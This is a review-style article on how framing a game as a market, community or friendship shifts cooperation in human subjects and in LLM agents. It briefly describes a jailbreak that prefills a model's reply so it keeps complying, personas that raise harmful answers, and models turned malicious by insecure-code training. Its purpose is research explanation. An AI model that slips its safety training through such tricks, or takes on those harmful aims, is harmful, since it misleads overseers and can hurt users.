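# Institutional framing of AI agents: how familiar social settings steer multi-agent behaviour

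## Settings as prompts: the idea and its roots in human experiments

Institutional framing means presenting a situation to its participants as a recognisable human institution, such as a market, a court, a company or a village meeting. For example, suppose two strangers receive 20 dollars each. Any money they put into a common pot grows by half, and they then split the pot equally, regardless of how much each put in. One pair reads that this is an investment contest, and another pair reads that it is a fund for a new village well. The sums and choices are the same in both versions, so if people put more into the well than into the contest, the description must be the reason.

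Researchers now ask the same question about groups of language-model agents. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A later stage, post-training, gives it the manner of an assistant and its habits of complying with or refusing requests. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to an environment where it can act over several steps. At each step it reads the current state of the environment, outputs an action and reads the result, often with a memory of earlier steps and tools such as a web browser. Developers usually give it a system prompt, a block of text that stays at the start of everything the model reads and may state who it is, where it is and what it must not do.

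In a multi-agent simulation, several agents share one environment. An ordinary program sends each agent a text describing the situation and what the others have done, turns each reply into a move (a price, a vote, a post), works out the outcome and sends the next round of texts. A simulated town can be little more than a few paragraphs of description and a program that tracks what happens.

An agent receives its setting mostly as text, in the same input as its goals and rules. This makes the setting very easy to change, but someone can also easily change several things at once without noticing. It therefore helps to separate institutional framing into its parts.

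The *social label* is the name or story attached to a situation, such as "village fund" or "investment contest"; changing it leaves the actions and payoffs the same. A *role* is the position that the description assigns to a participant, such as treasurer, trader or judge. It may come with a persona, which is a sketch of character or background. *Rules of interaction* determine who may act, in what order, who sees what, and how separate actions produce a joint result. A village meeting that votes openly and then binds everybody has different rules from a market where each trader acts alone, whatever the two are called. *Instructions* state what a participant should aim for or avoid. The instruction "everyone must pay their share" is only a stated norm; it becomes an enforced rule when the environment collects the share regardless of what anyone decides. The *interface* is the form in which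 actions are offered, such as a payment button, an upvote or a list of bids. The conduct of the *other participants* is also part of the setting, and after a few rounds it may make up most of it.

A simulated town usually combines all of these, so if its agents behave like townspeople, that alone does not show which part was responsible. Decades ago, experimenters isolated the effect of the label on human subjects by using games in which they could hold the payoffs fixed.

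### Payoffs and the Prisoner's Dilemma

A payoff is what a participant gains or loses from each combination of choices. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game with an awkward arrangement of payoffs. Mollerstrom (2013), in *Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics*, reports experiments that used these amounts, in Swedish kronor (about 7.5 to the dollar):

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
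|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 50 each | 5 for Player 1, 80 for Player 2 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 80 for Player 1, 5 for Player 2 | 20 each |

If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 gets 50 by cooperating and 80 by defecting. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 gets 5 by cooperating and 20 by defecting. Defecting earns Player 1 more either way, and the same holds for Player 2, so two players who care only about their own money end up with 20 each when they could have had 50 each. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own.

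The common pot described at the start is a public goods game, which has the same tension but allows contributions and groups of any size. Each dollar in the pot becomes $1.50, and the giver gets back 75 cents of it. Each player leaves with $30 if both contribute everything and $20 if neither contributes. If only one contributes everything, that player leaves with $15 and the other with $35. For players who care only about money, the Nash equilibrium is to contribute nothing.

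Real people contribute much more than nothing in this game, and how much they contribute depends on more than the payoffs. Mollerstrom used the game to test the effect of a quota. Sixteen people at a time were randomly assigned a colour, orange or purple, and did some arithmetic. Eight of them then entered a selected group and played. When there were eight people of each colour, the best four of each got in, and group members contributed over half of their money. When there were twelve orange players and four purple ones, the quota admitted four orange players and all four purple players, whatever the purple players' scores. Contributions were then only about 30 percent, among orange and purple players alike. The unequal numbers did not lower contributions when selection was by chance instead of arithmetic. Giving participants a fairness argument for the quota made them rate it as fairer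 but did not increase their contributions.

Mollerstrom's participants took their money home, but a language model playing the same game usually receives payoffs as numbers in a prompt and may have no stake in them.

### One game, two names

The earliest experiments of this kind told players directly what their motives should be. In 1958 the psychologist Morton Deutsch had some players of a Prisoner's Dilemma read that they should consider themselves partners and care about each other's welfare, and had others read that their only motive should be to win as much as they could. By the terms above, these were instructions, and unsurprisingly they worked. Eiser and Bhavnani (1974) more subtly described the game as either an international negotiation or a business transaction, and found more cooperation when it was described as a negotiation.

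The best-known test is *The Name of the Game* (2004), by Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross. At Stanford, 48 male students played seven rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The instructions called it the Wall Street Game for half of them and the Community Game for the other half, and were otherwise neutral. The researchers chose students whom people in their residence knew well enough to rate as likely cooperators or defectors. In a second study, conducted in Hebrew, 40 Israeli trainee pilots played either the Bursa ("stock exchange") Game or the Kommuna Game, and their flight instructors rated them in the same way.

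The communal name raised first-round cooperation in both groups by about 30 to 40 percentage points or more, according to a summary of the paper in the blog post *Paper - The name of the game* (2012). Cooperation then fell as players answered defection with defection, but it stayed higher under the communal name. Players with a reputation for cooperating did not cooperate more than those with a reputation for looking after themselves.

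The forecasts are in some ways the more interesting result, because the raters knew these people and still underestimated the effect. According to the blog, they moved their predictions by only 15 to 20 points even when the change of name was made plain to them. Mollerstrom describes the pilots' study more starkly, saying that the trainees expected more cooperation from one another in the Kommuna Game, while the instructors' forecasts did not differ between the names at all. In both accounts, participants seem to have noticed something that outside observers discounted.

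These studies were small, with 88 players in all, and the repeated rounds make the results harder to interpret because someone who cares only about money may cooperate early to keep the partner cooperating for a while. It is also unclear which of the two names affects behaviour. *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game* (Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz, 2019) cites an experiment by Engel and Rand in which players under a neutral description behaved like players under a cooperative one. If that holds more widely, "Wall Street" lowers cooperation more than "Community" raises it.

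### Does a label change what people want, or what they expect?

A name could have this effect in two main ways. It might change preferences, so that people in a game named after a community care more about the other player or feel more obliged to act decently. Or it might change only their beliefs about what the other player will do.

The second route can work only if players care a little about more than money, since in a Prisoner's Dilemma defection pays better whatever the other player does. Suppose a player dislikes exploiting people and loses 0.8 of a krona's worth of satisfaction for every krona by which they finish ahead. With the payoffs in the table, defecting on a cooperator brings this player 80 kronor but puts them 75 ahead, so it is worth 80 − 0.8 × 75 = 20, while cooperating with a cooperator is worth 50. Against a defector, cooperating is still worth 5 and defecting 20. The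 player therefore wants to match whatever the partner does. If both players have these preferences, there are two equilibria, one where both cooperate and one where both defect. Game theorists call this a stag hunt.

If *p* is the chance that the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 50*p* + 5(1 − *p*) and defecting is worth 20, so cooperating is better when *p* is above one third. A name that raises this player's estimate of *p* from just under a third to just over it will change their choice from defecting to cooperating, even if it doesn't make them any kinder.

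In 2012, Mollerstrom, Tore Ellingsen, Magnus Johannesson and Sara Munkhammar published experiments designed to separate the two accounts. In the first, 448 first-year students in Stockholm made a single choice, for real money, in either the Stock Market Game or the Community Game. When two students chose at the same time, 26.4 percent cooperated under the market name and 44.9 percent under the community name. For the remaining students, a computer chose on the partner's behalf, cooperating as often as real players had under the same name. The partner only received the money and didn't know what the game was. In this version, the name made little difference, with 26.8 percent cooperating under the market name and 28.7 percent under the community name.

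That is hard to reconcile with the idea that "Community" makes people more generous, because the passive partner still stood to gain from generosity. It does not fully fit the invented player either, who should care only about the odds of meeting cooperation, and those were the same as before. Mollerstrom prefers a model in which people are generous to a partner who is worse off and who they do not think is selfish. Under this model, people have less reason to be generous to a partner who makes no choice.

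People might also cooperate in a "community" to look good, so a second experiment let the passive partner learn about the game and see the decider's choice. The names again made no significant difference among the 137 students who decided.

In the third experiment one student moved first and the other replied. The second student already knew the first move, so a label that works through beliefs should not affect the reply, while a label that makes people kinder should produce more cooperative replies. Among 272 students, neither the first moves nor the replies differed significantly between the names. This result calls for some caution because all of these students came from the Stockholm School of Economics, where the gap in the first experiment had been smaller in absolute terms (20.7 against 34.6 percent) and just short of significance. A gap of that size could easily go undetected with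 roughly 68 pairs per name. The experiment also took place in 2009, when, according to the paper, the financial crisis may have changed what students associated with a stock market. The replies are still fairly persuasive evidence, because students answered cooperation with cooperation at practically the same rate under both names.

Dictator games offer an even simpler check. One player divides a sum and the other has no say, so the divider doesn't need to predict what the other will do. Mollerstrom mentions follow-up data in which the social label had no effect in this game. Goerg and colleagues compared the dictator game directly with the Prisoner's Dilemma, though they changed the wording of the choice rather than naming the setting. Some of their 298 participants in Cologne could give money to the other person, while others could take the other person's money, and the possible outcomes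 were the same in both versions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation was more than twice as high in the giving version, and players also expected more cooperation from each other. In the dictator game, neither generosity nor expectations changed significantly.

Goerg and colleagues point to exceptions to this rule in dictator experiments by Capraro and Vanzo, where words such as "steal" and "donate" strongly shifted choices. But calling an act stealing is a moral judgement, which goes well beyond naming the place where it happens.

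The same name also does not always push behaviour in the same direction. In a repeated game where one player moved before the others, *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) found higher contributions under "Wall Street" than under "Community", and the difference disappeared once the analysis took players' beliefs into account. Mollerstrom notes a study by Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt in which a community label failed to help, apparently because the participants thought poorly of their own community. Both results fit much better with the idea that the word "community" calls up what people expect of the communities they know than with the idea that it has a fixed power to make people cooperate. The issue is still unsettled, however. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* measured preferences and beliefs separately in a series of public goods games,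 found mixed effects of framing, and concluded that both preferences and beliefs help to predict who cooperates.

### Settings that players bring with them

Sometimes players come up with a label for a game when nobody gives them one. Around 2000, a group of anthropologists took economic games to small-scale societies across the world. *Experimental Economics in the Bush* (Engineering & Science) describes the arrangements through the account of Jean Ensminger, who had by then studied the Orma, cattle herders in northern Kenya, for nearly 25 years. People played one game, once, for real money worth about a day's wage, and never learned who their partners were.

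Orma men who played a public goods game immediately recognised it as a *harambee*, the collection that Orma households take up when the community wants a road or a school, and they named it "the harambee game". They contributed 58 percent of their money on average, and a quarter of them contributed everything. When university students play one-shot public goods games, a large share commonly give nothing.

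The pattern of who gave is better evidence of the custom's influence than high contributions alone, which might only show that the Orma are generous. In a real harambee, wealthier households are expected to give more than poorer ones. In the game, wealth was the only significant predictor of contributions in an analysis that also included age, education and income. The Orma also played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. They did not associate that game with harambee, and wealth did not predict how they played it. So the Orma seem to have applied the rule that the rich give more only where they recognised the institution it belongs to.

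A game without a name may still remind its players of something, so an unlabelled description may not be neutral. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* reports that the associations people form for themselves in a public goods game have much the same effect as labels.

Political scientists have a general account of behaviour like this. In *The logic of appropriateness*, Olsen and March describe human action as following rules that people regard as natural and legitimate, and that belong to a role, an identity or an institution. The blog post *The Logic of Appropriateness* (2007) reduces this to three questions a person asks before acting: what kind of situation is this, who am I, and what is appropriate for someone like me to do here? In *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders*, March and Olsen (1998) contrast it with a logic of anticipated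 consequences, in which people choose the action they expect to bring about what they want.

The label experiments do not fully support either logic. If people simply did what suits a community, the community name should have had an effect in the dictator game and with the passive partner, but it did not. Expected consequences seem to explain those cases better. The Orma results are harder to explain this way. A belief that others will contribute could explain why everyone gives more, but not why the rich should give more than the poor. A duty that comes with being rich at a harambee does explain that difference. Joel Leibo and colleagues have since built a theory that applies the appropriateness questions to language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about how people behave in markets, courts and villages.

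## Why a described setting changes what a language model does

Every explanation of why a setting affects an agent starts from how a language model produces text. The model takes in everything written so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks one token, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An agent may generate a hundred tokens this way before it puts $15 into a village fund, and the description of the village is part of the input for each one.

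A description that slightly changes how a reply begins can have a larger effect on the rest of it. Suppose the description makes an agent slightly more likely to begin with "As neighbours, we" than with "To come out ahead, I". The model continues from whichever opening it writes, and "should all pay our share" follows the first much more naturally than the second. One common way around safety training relies on the same effect. A person can write the start of the model's reply ("Sure, I'm happy to help you"), and the model then tends to carry on complying, as *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, 2026) points out. In a group, the finished message also becomes part of the other agents' inputs, so the effect can spread to them.

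### A mixture of possible situations

A description usually leaves some doubt about what kind of situation it describes. If *s* stands for a possible situation and "context" for everything in the model's input, the chance of an action is

P(action | context) = Σₛ P(s | context) × P(action | s, context)

The first factor is how strongly the text points to situation *s*. The second is how likely the action is if the text does describe *s*. The sum runs over all the situations the text might describe.

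Suppose there are only two possible situations, a community project and a contest, and an agent cooperates with probability 0.9 in the project and 0.3 in the contest. If the description sounds mostly like a contest, so that the project has a weight of 0.2 and the contest 0.8, the chance of cooperation is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. A new description that raises the project's weight to 0.8 increases the chance to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, even though the payoffs and the agent's conduct within each situation stay the same.

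The numbers in this illustration are invented, and no one has measured this mechanism in an agent. Any probability can be split up this way, for any list of situations, so the formula cannot be wrong and does not explain anything by itself. It becomes a claim about language models only if something in their behaviour or internal workings corresponds to the weights.

It does help explain experiments in which a setting has no effect. In the example, cooperation changes by 0.6 (the gap between 0.9 and 0.3) times the change in weight. A label could fail because it hardly changes the weight, perhaps because the rules have already made the situation obvious. It could also fail because the agent acts the same way in both situations, for example if post-training has made it cooperative everywhere. In that case, even a very vivid label would have no effect.

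Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.8 changes the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, so by Bayes' rule the new text must be sixteen times as likely to appear in a community project as in a contest. Two independent cues that are each four times as likely would be enough, and would raise cooperation from 0.42 to 0.60 and then to 0.78. A third such cue would raise it only to about 0.86.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a formula of this form, with "concepts" in place of situations. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, up to 128 example questions with answers that fitted a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, and measured how likely the model was to answer a new question in the same vein. As examples were added, the probability rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off, much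 as it would if the model were accumulating evidence. The fitted formula predicted results left out of the fitting with an average correlation of 0.98. This is good support for the arithmetic, but the model picked up these personas from dozens of examples, and a sentence that names an institution is a much shorter cue. A good fit also doesn't show that the model carries out this calculation internally.

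### Whose behaviour the model continues

Marks and colleagues credit the simulator account to several earlier writers, including Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous janus in 2022 and Murray Shanahan and colleagues in 2023. The account starts from the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text by all kinds of people. To do this, it has to learn how they think and talk. It can then continue a miser's speech as readily as a saint's, and the miser's aims belong to the character, not the model. This was easy to notice in early models. A plain question might get a poor answer, but asking how a very clever AI would answer it got a better one, because the model was then continuing a different kind of text.

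On this account, a setting changes which characters are likely to be present and what is likely to happen to them. Marks and colleagues mention that a model might continue a story in which a helpful assistant slowly becomes corrupt, even though the assistant never plans this. Similarly, a feud could develop in a simulated village mainly because villages in novels have feuds.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, suppose that a person answers the three questions in March and Olsen's logic of appropriateness roughly as a language model would, by completing a pattern. In their example, Alice is hungry, likes apples and sees an apple and a banana on the table. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, the likely continuation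 is that she eats the banana. Remembering that eating apples is forbidden would have the same result here, but it would also affect what she does with apples on other days. Alice does not have to calculate which choice has the best outcome in any of these cases.

This theory is compatible with the simulator account but also explains where standards come from. For Leibo and colleagues, conduct among strangers is a norm when the community habitually approves of it or disapproves of its opposite. The name of a setting should then matter less than how its members react to one another, and those reactions can change what is appropriate. The theory also explains why chatbots so often sound like corporate helplines. They rarely have information about who they are talking to or where, so only the blandest language is safe everywhere. A description of the setting supplies some of that information.

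Leibo and colleagues also consider societies made up only of machines. If machines copy human norms imperfectly, and some of the altered norms spread better than others, norms could evolve without human involvement. Machines might punish one another by restricting access to data, computing power or the network. If humans had no way to express disapproval, the norms could drift away from human values, possibly dangerously. But Leibo and colleagues think such societies are unlikely on Earth, where human institutions are well established, and expect societies that mix humans and machines instead.

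Marks and colleagues propose the persona selection model, in which the first stage of training produces many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In their account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, and gives more weight to characters who would have replied that way. Some of the best support comes from models trained to write insecure code, which later expressed a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was practically the same, but writing it on request is not a sign of malice. So a description of the situation can affect what a model learns in training as well as what it does afterwards.

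Post-training leaves a range of versions of the Assistant, and the context still helps select among them. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. One extreme possibility is that the underlying model has alien aims of its own and only uses the Assistant as a mask. The other is that the model is a neutral engine and all the aims belong to its characters. In between, training might produce a simple mechanism that picks whichever character keeps the user engaged, even if none of the characters cares about engagement.

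One of their experiments suggests that the trained character can affect more than its own dialogue. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a dice problem (heads) and a script for poisoning a city's water (tails). Asked to continue the user's message with the result of the flip, the model wrote heads 88 percent of the time and tails 1 percent. Over many such pairs of tasks, the version from before post-training stayed near 50 percent. If a language model also narrates the events in a simulated town, it might skew the results of harvests and elections toward what the trained character prefers.

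### Doing what the user seems to want

A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve characters or communities, is that post-training rewards a model for working out what the user wants and doing it. A user who calls a game a community project probably wants to see cooperation, so the model may cooperate to follow an implied instruction. Psychologists have the same problem with human subjects, who pick up hints about what the experimenter hopes to find and act on them.

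The implied-instruction account is very hard to tell apart from the others in an ordinary label experiment, since they all predict more cooperation under the friendlier name. The formula fits it too, if *s* stands for what the user wants instead of where the agent is. Some changes to the experiment could separate the accounts. If the label works as a hint, its effect should shrink when the prompt adds that either choice is fine. The implied-instruction account also predicts little effect in a model without post-training, which has been trained on a lot of text about communities but not to please users. The experimenter could also move the label into a document that the agent finds while working and that the user doesn't seem to have written.

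Models don't treat everything in a prompt as a hint to follow. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), four models played 50 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with a prompt that named mutual defection as the equilibrium. When the models had to answer with an action alone, the three larger ones cooperated in every round, and removing the sentence about the equilibrium made no difference. But naming an equilibrium is a weaker hint than a request, so this is only modest evidence against the account.

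### When setting, role and trained character conflict

The accounts differ most clearly when parts of a scene favour different actions. For example, an agent might be placed in a smugglers' camp where nobody informs on anybody. Its role is quartermaster, so it must report missing goods to the chief, who beats thieves. A hungry boy has taken a loaf. The model's post-training has made it honest and reluctant to cause harm.

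| Account | What the quartermaster does | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Whatever a quartermaster in this kind of story would probably do | More text about the camp, the chief or the boy; the trained character is only a starting weight |
| Appropriateness | Whatever the camp approves of in a quartermaster | Seeing the others praise or punish someone for reporting |
| Persona selection | Plays the part with the Assistant's scruples, perhaps admitting that a loaf is missing while pleading for the boy | Anything that draws the model away from the Assistant, such as a long role-play |
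| Implied instruction | Whatever the author of the prompt seems to want | A plain sentence stating what the author wants |

The case is invented, and supporters of each account could probably adjust their prediction. The simulator and persona selection accounts differ mostly in degree. Marks and colleagues accept that a long enough run of examples can make the Assistant comply with almost anything, because the examples become overwhelming evidence about what the Assistant is like. The practical question is how firmly the model keeps to its trained character when a setting or role conflicts with it.

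### Evidence from inside the models

As a language model processes text, it computes numbers called activations. Some patterns in these activations correspond to character traits, and interpretability researchers can change the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening these patterns. Anthropic calls them persona vectors. According to Marks and colleagues, training data and system prompts both shift these patterns, which fits the idea that post-training and prompts select from the same set of characters.

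*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared the average activations of three open models as they answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles. In all three models, the roles differed most along a line from fantastical figures, such as ghosts and bards, to evaluators and consultants, and the default Assistant was near the consultants' end. When the version of Gemma 2 27B from before post-training processed the same answers, the main differences between roles were nearly identical to those in the post-trained version. This supports the claim that post-training places the Assistant within a range of characters the model has already learned.

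Ordinary jobs are near the Assistant on this map. Models playing roles such as lawyer or debugger usually still identified as an AI. When Lu and colleagues gave Qwen 3 32B the role of a debugger and asked its name, it said it was Qwen, a language model. After they pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it called itself Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. So an agent that plays a clerk or a judge may keep more of its trained character than one that plays a pirate.

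Models are only loosely tied to the Assistant persona, though. The three models gave harmful answers 65 to 88 percent of the time when prompts assigned them a persona likely to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent for the same questions without a persona. Distance from the Assistant was only moderately correlated with harm. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from it, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Conversations about coding and writing kept the models near the Assistant, while emotional conversations and philosophical ones about AI drew them away. A model's position depended mostly on the latest user message. If that also holds in groups of agents, what another agent has just written could matter more than a scene described at the start.

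The form of the description may also matter. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that begin "You are" with requests for a story. They split the activations of Gemma-3-4B, another small model, into thousands of separate features. In the middle layer they examined, the default Assistant shared 44 features with the roles the model played (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) but only 7 with the stories. The features that most directly bring out Assistant-like behaviour stayed partly active during role-play and were absent from stories in the later layers, although there were very few of these features. A simulation that addresses each agent as "you" may therefore keep more of the trained character than one in which a single model writes the whole town as fiction.

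All of this concerns characters, and there is less evidence about settings. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's activations on Dictator Game prompts that are identical except for one word describing the persona. The same comparison with "village" and "market" would help to show whether models also have internal patterns for institutions.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos examined the internal computation of Llama-3-8B, the only one of their four models that mostly defected. A model computes its output in layers, and they estimated which action each of Llama's 32 layers favoured. The first 24 favoured defection. Later layers favoured cooperation, whose probability reached 0.95 before the last layer lowered it to 0.39. They could change the model's choice from certain defection to near-certain cooperation by adjusting a single pattern inside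 the model.

Removing the game's name and rescaling the payoffs did not eliminate this pattern, but replacing the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels did. The larger models' unbroken cooperation depended on the same two words. This looks more like a response to the names of the actions than a judgement about the whole situation. Llama-3-70B also went from cooperating in every round to defecting in nearly every round when it had to reason step by step before choosing.

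## The same game under different social labels

Researchers can repeat the Wall Street and Community experiments with a language model just by changing a few words in a prompt. It is harder to make sure that the new words change only the label.

### Holding the game fixed

To isolate the effect of a label, an experimenter writes several stories around the same actions and payoffs, runs each version many times to even out the randomness in the model's choices, and compares how often the model cooperates. If the model cooperates in 70 of 100 runs when the game is described as a village fund and in 40 of 100 when it is described as an investment contest, the label has an effect of 30 percentage points. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) uses the term "strategic robustness" to mean that a model's mix of actions stays the same under any rewording that preserves the payoffs.

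Even when the payoffs are equal, though, two prompts can differ in more than one way. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) contains two prompts for the same ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, both with the goal of maximising total points. One names the game and offers the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect". The other leaves out the name and offers a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain. "Exploit" is a morally loaded word, much as "steal" was in the dictator experiments with people. Leaving out the name also removes a strong reminder of the textbooks that give defection as the correct answer. If a model behaved differently under the two prompts, either change could be the reason.

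A cleaner test would call the actions C and D, keep the stated goal and number of rounds fixed, and change only the words that identify the setting. It would also include changes unrelated to the setting for comparison. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) compares three framings of one payoff matrix, and separately varies whether the model sees the earlier rounds as a table or as a narrative. If a label has no more effect than swapping a table for a narrative, its effect is hard to interpret as a response to an institution.

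The label should also appear with more than one game. A model that cooperates with a friend in a Prisoner's Dilemma may have weighed the friendship against the points, or it may have ignored the points altogether. Changing the payoffs helps to distinguish these cases. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, used four games with the following payoffs to the player who is choosing:

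| Game | Both cooperate | Only you cooperate | Only you defect | Both defect | Best choice for earning points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 | Defect, whatever the other does |
| Snowdrift (or Chicken) | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 | Do the opposite of the other player |
| Stag Hunt | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | Do the same as the other player |
| Prisoner's Delight | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 | Cooperate, whatever the other does |

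A model that cooperates equally often in all four games is not responding to the payoffs, so a label can easily change how often it cooperates. If it defects in the first game and cooperates in the last under every label, the payoffs determine its choices.

Testing the effect of a label requires several models because some already cooperate almost always or almost never. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in 98 percent of its Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2 percent. At those rates, a friendlier label could barely increase Claude's cooperation, and a more hostile one could barely reduce Grok's.

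### Friends, allies and enemies

Lorè and Heydari tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, which newer models have since replaced. They combined each of the four games with five contexts: a summit between two countries, a meeting between two chief executives, two industry leaders discussing environmental commitments, two teammates competing for promotion, and two friends. They ran each of the 20 combinations 300 times per model and always called the actions "C" and "D".

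GPT-3.5 mostly defected, even in Prisoner's Delight, where a player can only lose points by defecting. When Lorè and Hey​dari asked it to explain one such choice, it wrote that earning 2 points was better than earning 3. The context influenced its choices more than the game did, although neither explained much of its behaviour. This is roughly what one would expect from a model that could not reliably interpret the payoffs and had only the context to guide its choices.

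GPT-4 usually cooperated in Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Delight and defected in the other two games, but in the chat between friends it cooperated every time in all four. LLaMa-2 adjusted to the differences between the games more finely than GPT-4, but friendship still influenced its choices more than any other factor. *Same Game, Different Story* later reanalysed published cooperation rates for three models in the same four games, rather than replicating the experiments. Using a deliberately conservative adjustment, it estimated that friendship raises cooperation by about 31 percentage points compared with business.

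The problem with the friendship result is that it reflects an instruction at least as much as a label. The executives' prompt gave them the goal of earning the largest profit for their firm, while the friends' prompt told them to choose whatever most benefited their friendship and fitted their values. The same points measured success in both cases but stood for different things. Friendship was the only one of the five contexts in which the stated goal included the other player's interests. In one explanation, GPT-4 cited the shared objective of maintaining the friendship as a reason to cooperate.

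In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) replaced the handful of fixed prompts with thousands of stories. They had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 short stories for every combination of ten topics (such as business, sport and fifth-century politics), three relationships (allies, enemies or neutral acquaintances) and two kinds of world (real or imaginary). Each story described two options and their consequences, mostly in words, and ended with a question about what the model would do as one of the characters. In one, the head of the International Monetary Fund decides whether to attach strict conditions to loans while the World Bank faces the same decision.

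GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72 percent of the time, with neutral acquaintances 61 percent and with enemies 44 percent. Llama's range was narrower, from 54 percent with allies to 40 percent with enemies. The relationship therefore still affects cooperation when the goal doesn't include "preserve the friendship", but the effect is moderate and much weaker than in GPT-4, which cooperated unconditionally with friends.

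### In what sense the effect is predictable

Whether a story was set in the real world or an imaginary one changed GPT-4o's cooperation in some kinds of story, but not on average. It cooperated in 59 percent of cases in both worlds. In stories about allies in fifth-century global politics, its cooperation fell from 98 percent in the real world to 37 percent in an imaginary one, and the other two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama, showed a similar drop. Since GPT-4o's averages are equal, the imaginary world must have raised its cooperation in other kinds of story. Comparing only the averages would hide these differences.

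Cooperation also varied by topic in ways that would be hard to guess. Llama cooperated in 75 percent of stories about twenty-first-century global politics and 26 percent of those about sport. It cooperated in 54 percent of business stories but only 30 percent of those about US business, so the "business" label does not seem to have a fixed effect.

Robinson and Burden nevertheless call the variation largely predictable, because a statistical classifier could often predict a model's choice from the topic, the relationship, the kind of world and the order of the two options. It was right 74 percent of the time for Llama, 71 percent for Claude and 70 percent for GPT-4o. Always guessing "cooperate" would be right about 59 percent of the time for GPT-4o, so the gain is modest. The classifier was also trained on thousands of choices from the same 60 combinations it was tested on. That is much easier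 than predicting what a model will do in a new setting, which is what a developer would usually want to know.

Some of the variation has little to do with the setting. Each model saw every story twice, with the labels A and B swapped, and the swap changed the decision in 15 percent of cases for Llama and Claude and 21 percent for GPT-4o. The stories also do not always preserve the dilemma. In one published example, the emperor Theodosius II chooses between building up the army and investing in the economy. Both empires get moderate growth whether they both arm or both invest, so it isn't clear that either would gain from cooperating. In another, cooperation requires the prime minister of New Zealand to endorse a candidate in a US election, which a model might refuse to do however trustworthy the ally is.

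The drop from 98 to 37 percent may have occurred because the story-writing model came up with different kinds of cooperative acts for ancient alliances than for invented ones. Robinson and Burden do not settle on a cause.

Wording can strongly affect choices even when the setting stays the same. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models a vote in which everyone alive chooses A or B. Those who choose A always survive, and those who choose B die if they are in the minority. When the prompt stated these rules directly, the models chose B in 4.3 percent of trials. Another version stated that if A wins a majority, those who chose B die, and if B wins a majority, everyone survives. With that wording, the models chose B in 68.8 percent of trials. The rules are practically equivalent, but the second version never states that A is always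 safe, so the model has to infer it.

The effect varied by model family. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's went from choosing it 25 percent of the time to 35 percent, which was not a significant difference.

By contrast, when Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) paraphrased two of their prompts three times each in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, the cooperation of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 changed by only 1.8 percentage points on average. The results probably differ because these paraphrases kept the same emphasis, while Wang and Zhang's second version moved it from the individual's safety to the group's. An experimenter who writes a "community" story may easily shift the emphasis in the same way without noticing.

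### Stories that bring obligations with them

Backmann and colleagues studied what agents do when the profitable action is also wrong. Their simulation, MoralSim, puts agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma or public goods game, presented either neutrally or as one of three business dilemmas. In the first, two partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them. In the second, rival AI companies can gain users by training on data that violates people's privacy. In the third, two makers of household cleaner can save money by using a formula that harms the environment.

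The agents received no explicit goal. They played against opponents that always cooperated or always defected, and in some versions the simulation ended early if their earnings fell too low. All nine models cooperated more in the business dilemmas than in the neutral version:

| Model | Cooperation in the neutral version (%) | Cooperation in the business dilemmas (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8 | 76.3 |
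| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 68.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 48.7 |
| o3-mini | 20.1 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8 | 30.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
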